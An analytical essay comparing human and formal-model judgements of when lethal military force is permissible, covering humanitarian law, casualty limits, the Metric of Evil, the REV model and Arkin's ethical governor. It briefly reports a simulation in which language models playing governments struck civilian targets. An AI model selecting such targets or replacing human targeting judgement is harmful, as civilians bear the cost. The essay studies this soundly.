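# Human and formal-model judgements of when lethal force is permissible

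## What is being judged and how a model can score it

A permissibility judgement about lethal force is a judgement about whether a military action likely to kill people may go ahead. Commanders make these judgements with advice from lawyers and staff, within the limits of international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that govern conduct in war. Researchers have also built formal decision models, which are explicit rules or formulas that turn a description of an action into a verdict or a score. Some have compared the models' output with the judgements of officers, ethicists, lawyers and lay people on the same cases. Some writers hold that a formula can reproduce expert judgement, others that its builders can derive what is permitted from law and ethical rules, and still others that the decision must stay with people whatever the formula can do.

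On 17 March 2017, a United States aircraft bombed a building in the al-Jadidah neighbourhood of west Mosul, Iraq, to kill two Islamic State (ISIS) snipers on the second floor. The bomb killed them, but it also set off explosives that ISIS had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. According to military documents quoted by Frank Wolfe in Defense Daily in June 2021, Brigadier General John Richardson, who approved the strike, did not know that the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that Richardson would have refused the strike if he had known.

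Suppose a formula had scored the same strike. Given what Richardson believed about the building, it might well have agreed with him and returned "permissible", but so would a formula that permits everything. Given the true number of people inside, a sensible formula would have returned "not permissible", and by the investigator's account Richardson would have reached that verdict too. Agreement about a single strike therefore means very little. The person and the formula have to answer the same question from the same description, and their answers have to keep matching when the facts change.

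### The legal rules

*Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on attacks. Under its rule of distinction, parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A munitions factory qualifies, while a school normally does not unless soldiers are using it as a firing position, in which case it may. If there is doubt about whether a target is civilian, it is presumed to be.

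Military necessity does not justify setting such rules aside. *Military necessity*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines the principle as covering only measures that are needed for a legitimate military purpose and that the law does not otherwise prohibit. The only legitimate purpose is to weaken the other side's military capacity, so an attack that would not do this fails the test even if it would harm no civilians.

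The Protocol also requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least, so a strike that passes every other test can still be unlawful if a safer one was available.

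Gillard (2018) describes proportionality as the most apparent form of the balance between military necessity and humanity. The rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and Gisel stresses in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* that a reviewer has to go by the information reasonably available to the commander at the time. The death toll in Mosul therefore does not by itself settle whether the strike was disproportionate. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in the Red Cross study of customary law, found that the same rule exists in custom for both international and non-international conflicts.

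The rule provides no common unit for comparing military advantage with civilian harm. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing campaign of the previous year and observed that the comparison is often between "unlike quantities and values". The committee could settle extreme cases: an attacker may not bomb a refugee camp just because people in it are knitting socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing nearby does not make an ammunition dump immune. For the cases in between, it listed unresolved questions: what relative values to assign to military advantage and civilian harm, what to include in the totals, over what time and area to measure, and how much danger commanders must accept for their own troops to spare civilians. It left the relative values to the "reasonable military commander", but conceded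 that such commanders would not always agree in close cases.

It would be hard to draw up a fixed table of how many civilian deaths each type of target can justify. At the 2016 expert meeting in Quebec that Gisel reports, almost all who spoke on the point held that every civilian life weighs the same. The experts also agreed that the advantage of destroying an identical target, such as a tank, varies with the conflict. So the number of deaths that destroying one tank can justify also varies, even though each life counts equally. The 1987 Red Cross commentary does offer a rule for doubtful cases, which is that the interests of civilians should prevail. A programmer can use that rule to break ties, but needs another source for how many deaths a given military advantage can justify.

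### Four judgements that studies mix

In *To kill or not to kill*, Ni, Burns and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 studies of instruments for measuring life-and-death moral decisions, 17 of which used dilemmas. They found no consensus on what moral decision-making is. Researchers sometimes use "moral reasoning", "moral judgement" and "moral cognition" interchangeably.

There are at least four kinds of judgement to distinguish. Permissibility concerns whether anyone may take a given option. Ethical preference concerns which of two options is better, and one can be better even when both are forbidden. For example, attacking a hospital with ten patients is better than attacking one with two hundred, though neither is permissible. Wrongness, as experimenters usually ask about it, concerns an act that somebody has already done. Blame concerns the agent, comes in degrees, and depends on what the agent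 knew, intended and could have found out.

*May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, by Scheutz and Malle, reports an experiment that measured judgements of wrongness and blame separately. In it, 199 online participants read about a repairman, or a repair robot, in a coal mine. The agent could divert a runaway train towards a single miner, whose death would slow the train and save the four miners aboard. Participants said whether what the agent did was "morally wrong" or "not morally wrong", then rated blame on a scale from 0 to 100. When the agent diverted the train, 36 per cent called it wrong and the mean blame rating was 41.6. When the agent let the train run on, 16 per cent called it wrong and the mean blame rating was 21.5.

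Some participants blamed the agent for an act they had just called not wrong, so they were treating wrongness and blame as different questions. If only those who called the diversion wrong had assigned blame, the mean rating would have been at most 36, and it was higher. The participants were lay people and the case was not a military one, but the distinction also matters for modelling. Calibrating a model on blame ratings (choosing its weights so that its output matches those human answers) produces a model of blame rather than wrongness.

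Lawyers draw a similar line. The ICTY committee examined an attack of 12 April 1999 on a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia, in which two bombs struck a passenger train and killed at least ten people. The committee found that the bridge was a legitimate military objective. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in launching the second bomb after the first had hit the train, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. As Gisel notes, harm must be "clearly excessive" to be a war crime but only "excessive" to break the ordinary proportionality rule. A party to a conflict can therefore break the rule without any individual being guilty of a crime.

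### Three kinds of model

A filter rules out any action that fails even one of its written conditions, whatever the action's other merits. The ICRC's summary of the targeting rules already has this form: the weapon and tactics must be lawful, the target must be lawful, and the incidental harm must not be excessive. A filter handles distinction well enough once somebody has established what the target is, but it handles proportionality badly, because a human must either define "excessive" as a number or supply the judgement as an input. A filter also doesn't help in choosing among the actions it permits.

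A weighted sum ranks the options open to a commander. The builder selects the features that matter, gives each a weight (a number for how much it counts) and adds up the weighted values. With only military advantage M and expected civilian deaths C, the score is S = aM − bC, where a and b are positive weights. The option with the highest S ranks first even if none of the options is permissible, so the builder must add a cut-off to decide which ones the model permits. If the cut-off is S ≥ 0, the model permits an action when C ≤ (a/b)M. The ratio a/b is then the exchange rate between the two, the number of expected civilian deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. The Relative Ethical Violation model is also a ranking model, and it compares options by how far each violates a set of ethical principles.

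A test score measures a system's behaviour over many decisions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1) played the governments of unnamed nations, and recorded which targets they selected. One score is the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation, which was 3.47 for LLaMA-3.1 and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Another is the average expected deaths per strike on civilian and dual-use targets, meaning those with both civilian and military functions. Drinkall gave each type of target a fixed value based on past incidents: 5 deaths for a bridge on a supply route, 30 for a railway station, 210 for a hospital. Newer models have surpassed all three language models, so the method is more useful than the ranking. The casualty score omits military advantage, so it measures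 only one side of the proportionality comparison. The score is evidence of a system's tendencies, and a low one would not make any particular strike permissible.

### Comparing a person with a limit

Graded scenarios are sets of cases in which morally relevant features change step by step. They allow a direct comparison of a person with a filter or a weighted sum. In the invented set below, an officer considers dropping one bomb on two snipers. The military advantage is the same in every case, and only the expected civilian deaths change. The model permits the strike if no more than ten civilian deaths are expected.

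| Expected civilian deaths | Officer's verdict | Model's verdict | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | permissible | permissible | yes |
| 2 | permissible | permissible | yes |
| 5 | not permissible | permissible | no |
| 10 | not permissible | permissible | no |
| 20 | not permissible | not permissible | yes |
| 100 | not permissible | not permissible | yes |

The verdicts match in four of the six cases, or 67 per cent, but this figure depends on which cases are included. Adding two cases, with 200 and 500 expected deaths, would raise it to 75 per cent without any change in the officer or the model. The point at which the officer switches from accepting to refusing is more informative. This officer accepts two expected deaths and refuses five, so a limit of two, three or four would reproduce all six verdicts, and these cases do not distinguish between those limits. No limit would fit an officer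 who refused at two and accepted at five. In the weighted sum, this officer's answers imply that (a/b)M is at least two but less than five for this target. A more valuable target needs its own series of cases.

Lowering the model's limit to three would now produce a perfect match, but this would be calibration and would show little, since the researcher would have chosen the limit knowing the answers. The meaningful test is on held-out cases, which played no part in choosing the limit.

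### The noncombatant casualty value

US forces have used roughly this kind of limit, called the noncombatant casualty value. If a strike is expected to kill more civilians than this number, the commander must go to higher authority first. According to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), a value of zero means forces can hit the target with no chance of killing civilians.

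The practice grew out of an abandoned strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Retired Air Force officer Peter Gersten told Defense Daily that on 7 October 2001 a drone had Omar in view with four people around him. Gersten and his colleagues took the four for bodyguards, but a military lawyer said they were civilians, and Omar drove away. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set numerical limits in advance, largely, Gersten said, so that commanders could tell the lawyers to stand down. The limit was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Later limits varied with the target, from 30 for Osama bin Laden to typically zero for a low-level commander.

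That makes the value a crude exchange rate, but it was never the legal test. A strike could be disproportionate under the limit or lawful over it. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, complained that a limit of zero "far exceeds the standards of international law" and prolonged the war against ISIS. The limit also didn't work as a filter in practice. Gersten recalled asking the head of Central Command for a value of 15 in the middle of the night, and said the reply to such requests was always to do what he saw best.

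The Pentagon told Defense Daily in 2021 that it had stopped using the values in 2018 and had removed them from US doctrine because it found them neither effective nor useful. A return was still possible at that point. Recent writing still treats the value as current. Drinkall (2025) describes it in the present tense, but the thresholds cited there (30 for Iraq, 35 for Afghanistan) date from 2003 and 2008, so they are not evidence against the Pentagon's statement.

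Some people regretted the limit's removal. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, told Wolfe that lower limits had meant better outcomes for civilians. Marc Garlasco, a former targeting officer, thought less of the limit because the military did not check its predicted deaths against the actual ones. His objection also applies to any model that takes expected deaths as an input. If the estimate leaves out a hundred people in a building, a strike can satisfy even a limit of zero.

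### Supporting a judgement and replacing it

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for joint targeting, lawyers and staff advise the commander, who decides. A model can join the advisers or take the commander's place. Drinkall distinguishes chatbots that advise, systems that propose courses of action but cannot execute them, and agents that act on their own authority. Advice and proposals count as decision support as long as a person really decides. An agent with authority to act replaces that person's judgement, as does an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. The experts in Quebec had decision support in mind when they listed software for calculating expected civilian harm among the aids to a commander. Such software supplies one of the quantities the commander uses to judge whether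 the harm is excessive.

A model that replaces the commander has to reach the right verdict by itself, including in cases its builders did not foresee, and close agreement with good human judges is some evidence that it will. A model that advises the commander should instead be measured by the verdict the commander reaches after seeing its output. Even a model that agrees with human judges only moderately well might improve that verdict by flagging a strike that a tired staff had approved without enough scrutiny. A model with an excellent record of agreement might make the verdict worse if the commander stopped checking its output.

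## The case for models fitted to expert judgement

The psychologist Robyn Dawes concluded from studies of prediction that people who have to weigh several factors usually know which ones matter but are much worse at combining them. In one study, a formula using only students' grade averages and admissions-test scores predicted faculty ratings of them well. Dawes found that such formulas could beat human judges, sometimes even with randomly chosen weights, as long as someone had picked the right inputs. Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016) apply this finding to war in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*. They rely on people to identify what counts against a course of action, and use a weighted sum to combine those considerations.

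The argument is somewhat persuasive in a military setting. Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, cite a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq in which 28 per cent of soldiers and 31 per cent of marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. A formula applies the same weights however tired or stressed its user is. The weights are also written down, so others can dispute them, and a planner can change one input, such as the number of cultural sites destroyed, and run the formula again. Reed and Jones do not want the formula to replace the commander.

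Supporters of these models also argue that the collective judgement of experts is the best standard available, because no physical law or body of precedent gives the right verdict in such cases. They add that a model calibrated on dozens of experts draws on more views than any single adviser has.

However, this differs from what Dawes showed. The admissions formula and the human judges both predicted the faculty's ratings, which were separate from their own judgements. In the military models, the experts' answers are both the predictions the model is compared with and the thing it has to predict. The comparison can therefore show at most that a model agrees with the experts more than they agree with one another, not that it is right where they are wrong.

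### The Metric of Evil

The first attempt began with a US Army proposal to measure the "evil" of military actions, which a team at the University of Alabama in Huntsville turned into a working model. The team defined evil as intentional or anticipatable harm. The user describes two courses of action by their consequences, and the model identifies the lesser evil. For each action it calculates

E = Σ wᵢ · nᵢ^D · mᵢ^F

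where nᵢ is the amount of one kind of harm (the number of civilians killed, for example), mᵢ is a number for how far the actor intended or foresaw it, and wᵢ is its weight. The exponent F sets how much intention matters. The exponent D sets how much the amount matters: if D is 1, a hundred deaths count a hundred times as much as one, and if D is 0.5 they count only ten times as much. The list has 27 kinds of harm, including deaths, injuries and captures on each side, homelessness, unemployment, destroyed buildings, breaches of treaties and broken national promises. Users enter a high and a low estimate for each, along with their confidence in that range.

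The team calibrated the weights and exponents using ratings from 35 experts. Twenty were Army officers, non-commissioned officers or civilian employees, and 15 were religious professionals or professors. Each expert read two historical case studies and rated the parties' actions on a five-point scale from much more evil to much less evil. The cases included the Warsaw Uprising of 1944, the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 and Operation Enduring Freedom, the American campaign in Afghanistan. One question compared the United States' actions in Afghanistan with the Taliban's, and another compared them with those of the Cuban communists at the Bay of Pigs. The experts were judging what whole parties had already done, sometimes in different wars, which is very different from judging which options are permissible for a commander.

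In *Metric of Evil*, its own summary of the project, a University of Alabama in Huntsville team reports comparing its models with 50 human raters and 12 random ones on four historical scenarios. The best version agreed with the experts about as well as each human group did (military experts, other experts and non-experts).

The weights behind that result are odd. In the best-fitting version, civilian deaths have 90 per cent of the weight, civilians captured or missing have 7 per cent, and enemy fighters captured or missing have 3 per cent. Everything else, including wounded civilians, has zero weight. Presumably none of the 35 experts thinks that capturing a civilian matters but wounding one does not. A fit to four case studies can easily produce numbers like these, because a weight can change just to match the experts on one comparison. Reed and Jones say that four cases and 35 experts "do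 not support strong generalizations".

They also acknowledge that the metric only ranks actions and, as a weighted sum, has no cut-off for permissibility. To supply one, they suggest finding paradigm cases, meaning actions that experts already agree are permissible or impermissible, and comparing new actions with them. Anything less evil than a clearly permissible action would also be permissible, and anything at least as evil as a clearly impermissible one would be impermissible. But they offer no such cases for war, and many actions would presumably fall between the two sets.

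### From consequences to principles

The calibrated metric was close to a one-line rule. The best-fitting D was 0.5, so the number of civilian deaths mattered much less than whether there were any. (One sentence in Reed and Jones reverses the effect of D, but the equation is clear.) Reed and colleagues concluded that the experts seemed to be asking only whether an action was directly meant to cause civilian casualties, but doubted that this covered everything people consider. One participant had asked how many casualties are justified in defence of capitalism, democracy, communism or a warlord's power, which can't be answered from a list of harms. Some raters also disliked the team's definition of "evil" and used their own.

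So the team replaced harms with principles. The Relative Ethical Violation (REV) model, which the journal published online in 2015, takes as its inputs the ethical principles that each option violates. Its authors found candidates in four places: the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, a standard set of four principles from medical ethics, a US guide to the law of armed conflict, and just war theory as the Catholic catechism states it. They gave one point to a principle for appearing in either of the general lists and two points for appearing in either of the military ones, for a maximum of six. Four principles scored at least four points:

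- civilian non-maleficence, or avoiding harm to civilians (6 points)
- proportionality (5)
- necessity (4)
- prospect of success, or not inflicting harm for a lost cause (4)

Proper authority scored three points, too few to be included, and avoiding harm to combatants scored two. In the REV model, proportionality means not causing far more damage than the aggression caused. This differs somewhat from the legal rule and does not take military advantage into account.

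To compare options A and B, the model multiplies the extent to which each option violates a principle by that principle's weight, and then adds up the differences. As printed, the formula is

ΔV = Σ (v_Bj − v_Aj) · w_j

where v_Aj and v_Bj are the extents to which A and B violate principle j, and w_j is its weight. The model's output is always one of three answers: A, B or neither.

### Scenarios, raters and weights

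Reed and colleagues wrote six scenarios, one for each possible pair of the four principles. Each scenario offers two courses of action, each of which violates one principle of the pair and, as far as possible, nothing else. The researchers based the scenarios on real events but named the countries after randomly chosen colours, excluding red and blue because of their associations. Participants saw everything in random order and said which option was ethically preferable, "clearly" or "somewhat", or that neither was. They therefore compared the options but did not say whether any of the twelve was permissible.

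The survey had 141 participants: 51 military experts, 35 humanities experts and 55 non-experts. Participants classified themselves, and the categories were broad enough that a civilian government employee counted as a military expert and a social worker as a humanities expert. Neither category required experience of choosing targets or advising on the law.

To calibrate the model, the authors tried all 625 combinations of five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) for the four weights, then tested about 100 small random variations on the best one. The weights that matched the 86 experts best were 1.00 for civilian non-maleficence, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0.00 for prospect of success. The last column of this table shows what those weights imply in each scenario, if the model picks the option with the smaller weighted violation.

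| Scenario and its historical basis | Option A (principle violated) | Option B (principle violated) | Preferred under the calibrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine blockade (Japan, 1945) | Stop the blockade (civilians) | Continue it (necessity) | Continue it |
| Border village (Kashmir) | Ground assault (civilians) | Air strike (proportionality) | Air strike |
| Stabilisation (Afghanistan) | Urban sweep (civilians) | Keep to rural patrols (prospect of success) | Rural patrols |
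| Archipelago (Falklands, 1982) | Sink an escorting warship (necessity) | Sink a transport (proportionality) | Sink the transport |
| Last-ditch offensive (Battle of the Bulge) | Surrender unconditionally (necessity) | Counter-offensive (prospect of success) | Counter-offensive |
| Seized merchant ship (*Mayaguez*, 1975) | Military recovery (proportionality) | Seize a ship and negotiate (prospect of success) | Seize a ship and negotiate |

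### The border village by hand

In the second scenario, the participant decides for Green, a country in a low-level border conflict with Purple. Both countries have small nuclear arsenals. Purple troops have occupied a village in a disputed province and won't let the inhabitants leave. Green has two options, both certain to free the village. A ground assault would cause about 65 military casualties across both sides, around 700 civilian casualties and the loss of two cultural sites. Bombing a major Purple base just over the border would cause about 5,000 combatant casualties, mostly Purple, and damage or destroy ten landmarks and five utility plants, but no civilians would be hurt because Purple has evacuated them. Purple would probably see the air strike as a dangerous escalation.

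The authors coded the ground assault as violating civilian non-maleficence and the air strike as violating proportionality. If each violation counts as 1, the ground assault scores 1 × 1.00 = 1.00 and the air strike scores 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The air strike is the lesser violation, so the model should prefer it.

The printed formula gives the opposite answer. With the ground assault as A and the air strike as B, ΔV = (0 − 1) × 1.00 + (1 − 0) × 0.25 = −0.75. The paper's rule is to suggest A, the ground assault, when ΔV is below zero. Either the formula or the rule must have its signs reversed, since a model meant to reduce ethical violation can't recommend the option with more of it. The rule should be to prefer the option with the smaller total of weighted violations. The error is probably only in the printing. If the software had contained it too, calibration would have produced the weights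 in reverse order of importance, and the authors' reading of them would be backwards.

This calculation does not use the casualty figures. If there were 7 civilian casualties in the village instead of 700, the score would be the same unless somebody also changed the coding of the violation from 1 to a smaller number, and the paper gives no rule for doing that. The REV model leaves the hardest part of the judgement, how serious a violation is, to whoever codes the scenario, whereas the Metric of Evil at least took the casualty numbers as inputs.

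### How often the model and the experts agreed

Reed and colleagues counted two raters as agreeing on a scenario if both preferred the same option, however strongly, or if both answered "neither". They summarised the counts with a statistic called γ (gamma):

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of agreements and D the number of disagreements. It runs from −1, when two raters never agree, to 1, when they always do. Two raters who match on three scenarios out of six get a γ of 0. Statisticians normally use γ to compare how two raters rank pairs of items, but with this way of counting it is just the percentage of matches on a different scale, and (1 + γ)/2 converts it back.

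To measure how well experts agree with each other, the researchers split the 86 experts at random into two halves, compared every rater with one of the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times. They included a recalibrated Metric of Evil and 1,000 simulated raters who chose among the five responses at random. They also tried two variants of the REV model, one based only on harm to civilians and one that weights all four principles equally.

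| Rater | Mean γ with the experts | Answers that match an expert's |
|---|---|---|
| REV model, calibrated | −0.065 | 47% |
| Metric of Evil, recalibrated | −0.244 | 38% |
| Military experts | −0.246 | 38% |
| All experts | −0.252 | 37% |
| Non-experts | −0.259 | 37% |
| Humanities experts | −0.260 | 37% |
| Random responses | −0.273 | 36% |
| REV model, harm to civilians only | −0.378 | 31% |
| REV model, equal weights | −0.644 | 18% |

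Every γ is negative, so even the best rater in the table disagreed with the experts more often than not. The authors attribute this to disagreement among the experts, which they think may come from the difficulty of the dilemmas. That explanation is fair, and such disagreement does limit how well any model could score, but it also weakens the idea of an expert standard. An expert's answer matched another expert's 37 per cent of the time, a random response matched an expert's 36 per cent of the time, and non-experts did practically as well as the experts.

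The paper's main claim is that the calibrated model agrees with experts more than any other class of raters does, including the experts themselves. The figures support this claim, but whether they show that the model can combine principles is a separate question.

### Did the model beat the experts?

The checks that follow are not in the paper. They are inferences from its design and its published figures.

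When all the weights are equal, the two violations in a scenario cancel out and the model always answers "neither". The 18 per cent in the last row of the table is therefore the share of experts' answers that were "neither". The row for random responses confirms this. A random rater picks "neither" 20 per cent of the time and each of the other two options 40 per cent of the time, so if 18 per cent of the experts' answers are "neither", the expected match is about 36 per cent, which matches the measured figure.

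The 86 experts gave 516 answers in total. About 241 favoured the option that the calibrated model chooses, about 183 favoured the other option, and about 92 were "neither". A coin toss between the two options would match an expert about 41 per cent of the time, which is more often than the Metric of Evil or any group of human raters in the table, including the experts. This is because "neither" is an unpopular answer, so people who sometimes give it match the experts less often. The REV model never gives it in these six scenarios. The model matches an expert about nine percentage points more often than another expert does, and the coin toss does so about four points more often.

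The remaining lead also has a simple explanation. On any question, the most common answer matches a random person's answer at least as often as another random person's answer does. Suppose 47 per cent of a population choose one option, 35 per cent choose the other and 18 per cent choose neither. A rater who always gives the most common answer matches a random member 47 per cent of the time, while two random members match with a probability of 0.47² + 0.35² + 0.18², or about 38 per cent. That is very close to the 37 per cent measured for pairs of experts. Any model calibrated on the group would therefore be expected to match individual experts more often than they match each other, and this doesn't show that the model has better judgement.

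Each option in the six scenarios violates exactly one principle, so the model's answer depends only on which of the two violated principles has the larger weight. Weights of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would give the same six answers as 1.00, 0.65, 0.25 and 0.00, and so would 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. The study therefore measured the principles' order of importance, but not, for example, how many violations of proportionality are as bad as one harm to civilians. A commander whose options each violate several principles would need that information, and without it the model would be adding weights that the calibration could not determine. This is a problem for an argument about the virtues of adding, because in these scenarios the model never has more than one violation per option to add.

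The zero for prospect of success needs the same caution, because it means only that the principle came last. No scenario made the experts choose between an option with poor prospects and one that violated no principle, so their choices couldn't show whether prospects matter to them at all. Reed and colleagues say that the principle seemed relatively irrelevant to the experts and leave the explanation to future work.

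The paper also reports that harm to civilians did not overwhelm the other principles, contrary to the Metric of Evil's result. The weights can't show that, since a rule of "civilians first, everything else only as a tie-breaker" gives the same six answers. The low score of the variant that looks only at civilians can't show it either, because that variant always answers "neither" in the three scenarios without a civilian violation, and few experts did. The claim is still probably right, because many experts were evidently willing to put something else above harm to civilians. If the calibrated model did prefer the options that spared civilians, the same variant's score implies that experts chose those options at most 62 per cent of the time in the three scenarios where civilians were at stake. The figure is about 44 per cent if "neither" was equally common in all six scenarios.

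What the experts put above it is harder to say, because each pair of principles appears in only one scenario. An expert who preferred the ground assault in the border village may have cared a great deal about proportionality, or may have feared nuclear war, which the scenario mentions but none of the four principles directly covers. The calibration counts either motive as concern for proportionality. Using several scenarios for each pair would help separate the two motives.

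The authors fitted and scored the model on the same six scenarios, so there was no held-out test. The splits into halves don't provide one, because every split uses the same scenarios and the authors chose the weights by their performance across those splits. They could have run a partial test with the data they had. If the experts rank civilians above necessity and necessity above proportionality, the model predicts that they will rank civilians above proportionality, which is the comparison in the border village scenario. The authors could have left that scenario out of the calibration and then predicted it. They could have done the same with the Afghan scenario and the last-ditch offensive. The other three scenarios compare principles that are adjacent in the order, so the remaining scenarios can't predict them.

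The paper lists the four principles "in order of conjectured importance", and the calibrated weights follow that order exactly, which counts in the model's favour. If the authors chose that order before they saw the answers, they could have got the same 47 per cent without calibration. Four principles can be ordered in 24 ways, so the match would be modest but real evidence that informed people can say in advance what matters most.

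The significance tests overstate the evidence. The paper treats the 1,000 random splits as 1,000 observations and reports a probability below 0.001 for the difference between the REV model and the Metric of Evil. But the splits only reshuffle the same 86 people, so running more of them would make the result look stronger without adding any experts or scenarios. A rough calculation that treats the 516 answers as independent puts the REV model's match at 47 per cent, give or take four points. That makes its lead over a coin toss fairly convincing for these six scenarios, though the calculation ignores the paper's choice of the best-fitting weights. The result does not extend to new scenarios, which are the ones on which a commander would want advice.

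The study shows that the experts leaned slightly one way on these dilemmas and that a simple ranking of principles captures that lean. But it did not test whether a weighted sum combines considerations better than a person does, which was the reason for building one.

Reed and colleagues don't claim that the model reproduces how people think. They admit that the importance of a principle may depend on the situation (self-defence might outweigh justice in one case and not in another), and that it would be very hard to define weights for each type of situation. One participant remarked that there were often much better options than the two on offer. Reed and colleagues also warn that someone could manipulate the weights to justify a questionable action, and Reed and Jones devote part of their paper to what designers and users owe each other given such risks.

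### Later comparisons

Researchers have published more models since then, but few comparisons in which people and a formal model judge the same military action. The closest is in *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting* (Maathuis, 2020). Its model classifies an operation as "proportional", meaning allowed, or "disproportional", meaning prohibited. This is a better test than the REV study's because the output is a judgement of permissibility. The model uses fuzzy logic, in which an input such as collateral damage can be partly low and partly high at once, and rules combine these partial values into a verdict.

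Four military-technical experts, each with more than 15 years of international experience, judged two fictional cyber operations. In the first, a coalition tampers with the controls of a terrorist drone carrying three kilograms of explosive on its way to kill a president. The drone would then fly at random and might crash into someone else. Three experts called the operation disproportional and one called it proportional. In the second, the coalition shuts down a civilian pump station so that a ship loaded with chemical agents can't refuel, and all four experts called it proportional. The model's verdict matched the majority's in both cases.

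Maathuis reports this as an accuracy of between 75 and 100 per cent, but those figures are the shares of experts who agreed with the model on each case. There are still only two cases, and tossing a coin would get both right one time in four. The majority effect appears here as well. The model matched seven of the eight expert verdicts, or 88 per cent, while two experts picked at random from the four would agree with each other 75 per cent of the time on average. The evaluation improves on the REV study in that neither operation was used to build the model. But the same four experts supplied the model's inputs, including the damage estimates, so the comparison tests only the step from estimates to verdict. That is the right step to test for Dawes's argument, and the test would be worth repeating with a few hundred operations.

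The experts also suggested options that the model had not been given, which a model that only scores listed options can't do. For the drone, they suggested taking full control of it and landing it somewhere safe, or moving the president's speech. The REV participant similarly complained that the two-option scenarios left out other options.

*Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Scharringa, 2025) combines fuzzy rules with a neural network, which learns from examples. The paper tests four versions. Two classify operations as either proportional or disproportional. The one that excludes psychological harm from collateral damage was right 72 per cent of the time, and the one that includes it was right 64 per cent of the time. The versions with four grades of proportionality scored 61 and 68 per cent. The paper does not state who decided the correct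 answers, so these percentages can't be read as agreement with experts or anyone else. *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations based on SARSA and PPO Models*, which continues this line of work, compares two learning algorithms on the results of simulations.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of measure, scoring the "ethical performance" of a search drone in thousands of simulated missions. The drone gets credit for passing set thresholds, such as detecting a vehicle in half of the camera frames that contain one, and more credit if it does so under harder conditions. Users can adjust the tables that convert rain, fog and altitude into a level of ethical difficulty. This may be a sensible way to test a drone, but the score depends on thresholds and tables that people set beforehand and doesn't use anyone's verdict on a particular mission.

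Much larger datasets exist for civilian dilemmas. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) draws on data from the Moral Machine, an online game in which users decide whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The game has collected roughly forty million decisions from more than two hundred countries, whereas the REV survey collected 846 answers to six questions. With a dense enough set of cases, a researcher can vary one feature at a time, calibrate a model on some cases and test it on the rest. Traffic dilemmas can't provide the weights for a military model, but they show how much data one would need for its weights to be meaningful.

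## The case for models built from law and ethical rules

Eighty-six experts could all prefer an option that the law forbids, and a model calibrated on their answers would then recommend it. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing down the law, the mission's orders and sometimes an ethical principle, then building a program that permits an action only if it satisfies them. On this view, the model need not agree with anyone's survey answers, because the rules are the standard and people can also fail to meet it.

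The rules also have much wider backing than any panel of experts. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues count 196 states behind the 1949 Geneva Conventions and 174 behind the first of the later protocols. The experts behind the REV model, by contrast, agreed with one another barely more often than they agreed with random answers. When a rule-based program withholds fire, it can also print the rule it applied, so a lawyer can check the decision.

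Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, told the robotics website Robohub that the logic in his work doesn't have to be deep because it is "so explicit in many cases". That is true of a rule against bombing hospitals but much less true of proportionality.

### The ethical governor

Arkin and colleagues described the best-known model of this kind in 2009, in work funded by the US Army. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that controls an armed drone and the hardware that fires the weapons. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor either blocks it or chooses a weapon and a release position. Arkin hopes that robots will one day cause fewer civilian deaths than human soldiers do.

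Each rule in the governor is a short record with a type (prohibition or obligation), a source, a description for human readers, an on-off switch and a logical condition. The condition for the rule on cultural property, for example, is that the drone has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Prohibitions from the laws of war are stored in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. The rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire in a particular mission, are stored in short-term memory and can include obligations as well as prohibitions.

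When the control software proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor data, maps and orders into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone". A target counts as identified only if the drone's certainty exceeds a threshold that planners set before the mission.
2. It checks the prohibitions. If even one applies, the drone does not fire.
3. It checks the obligations. At least one must apply, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, or the drone does not fire.
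4. It searches for a weapon and a release position that keep collateral damage within a limit. If it finds none, the drone does not fire.

The third step makes the governor stricter than the law. International humanitarian law permits attacks on military objectives but does not generally require them, whereas the governor fires only if its orders require it to. It would therefore block a lawful but optional strike that a lawyer could correctly call permissible, and anyone comparing their judgements would have to allow for this difference.

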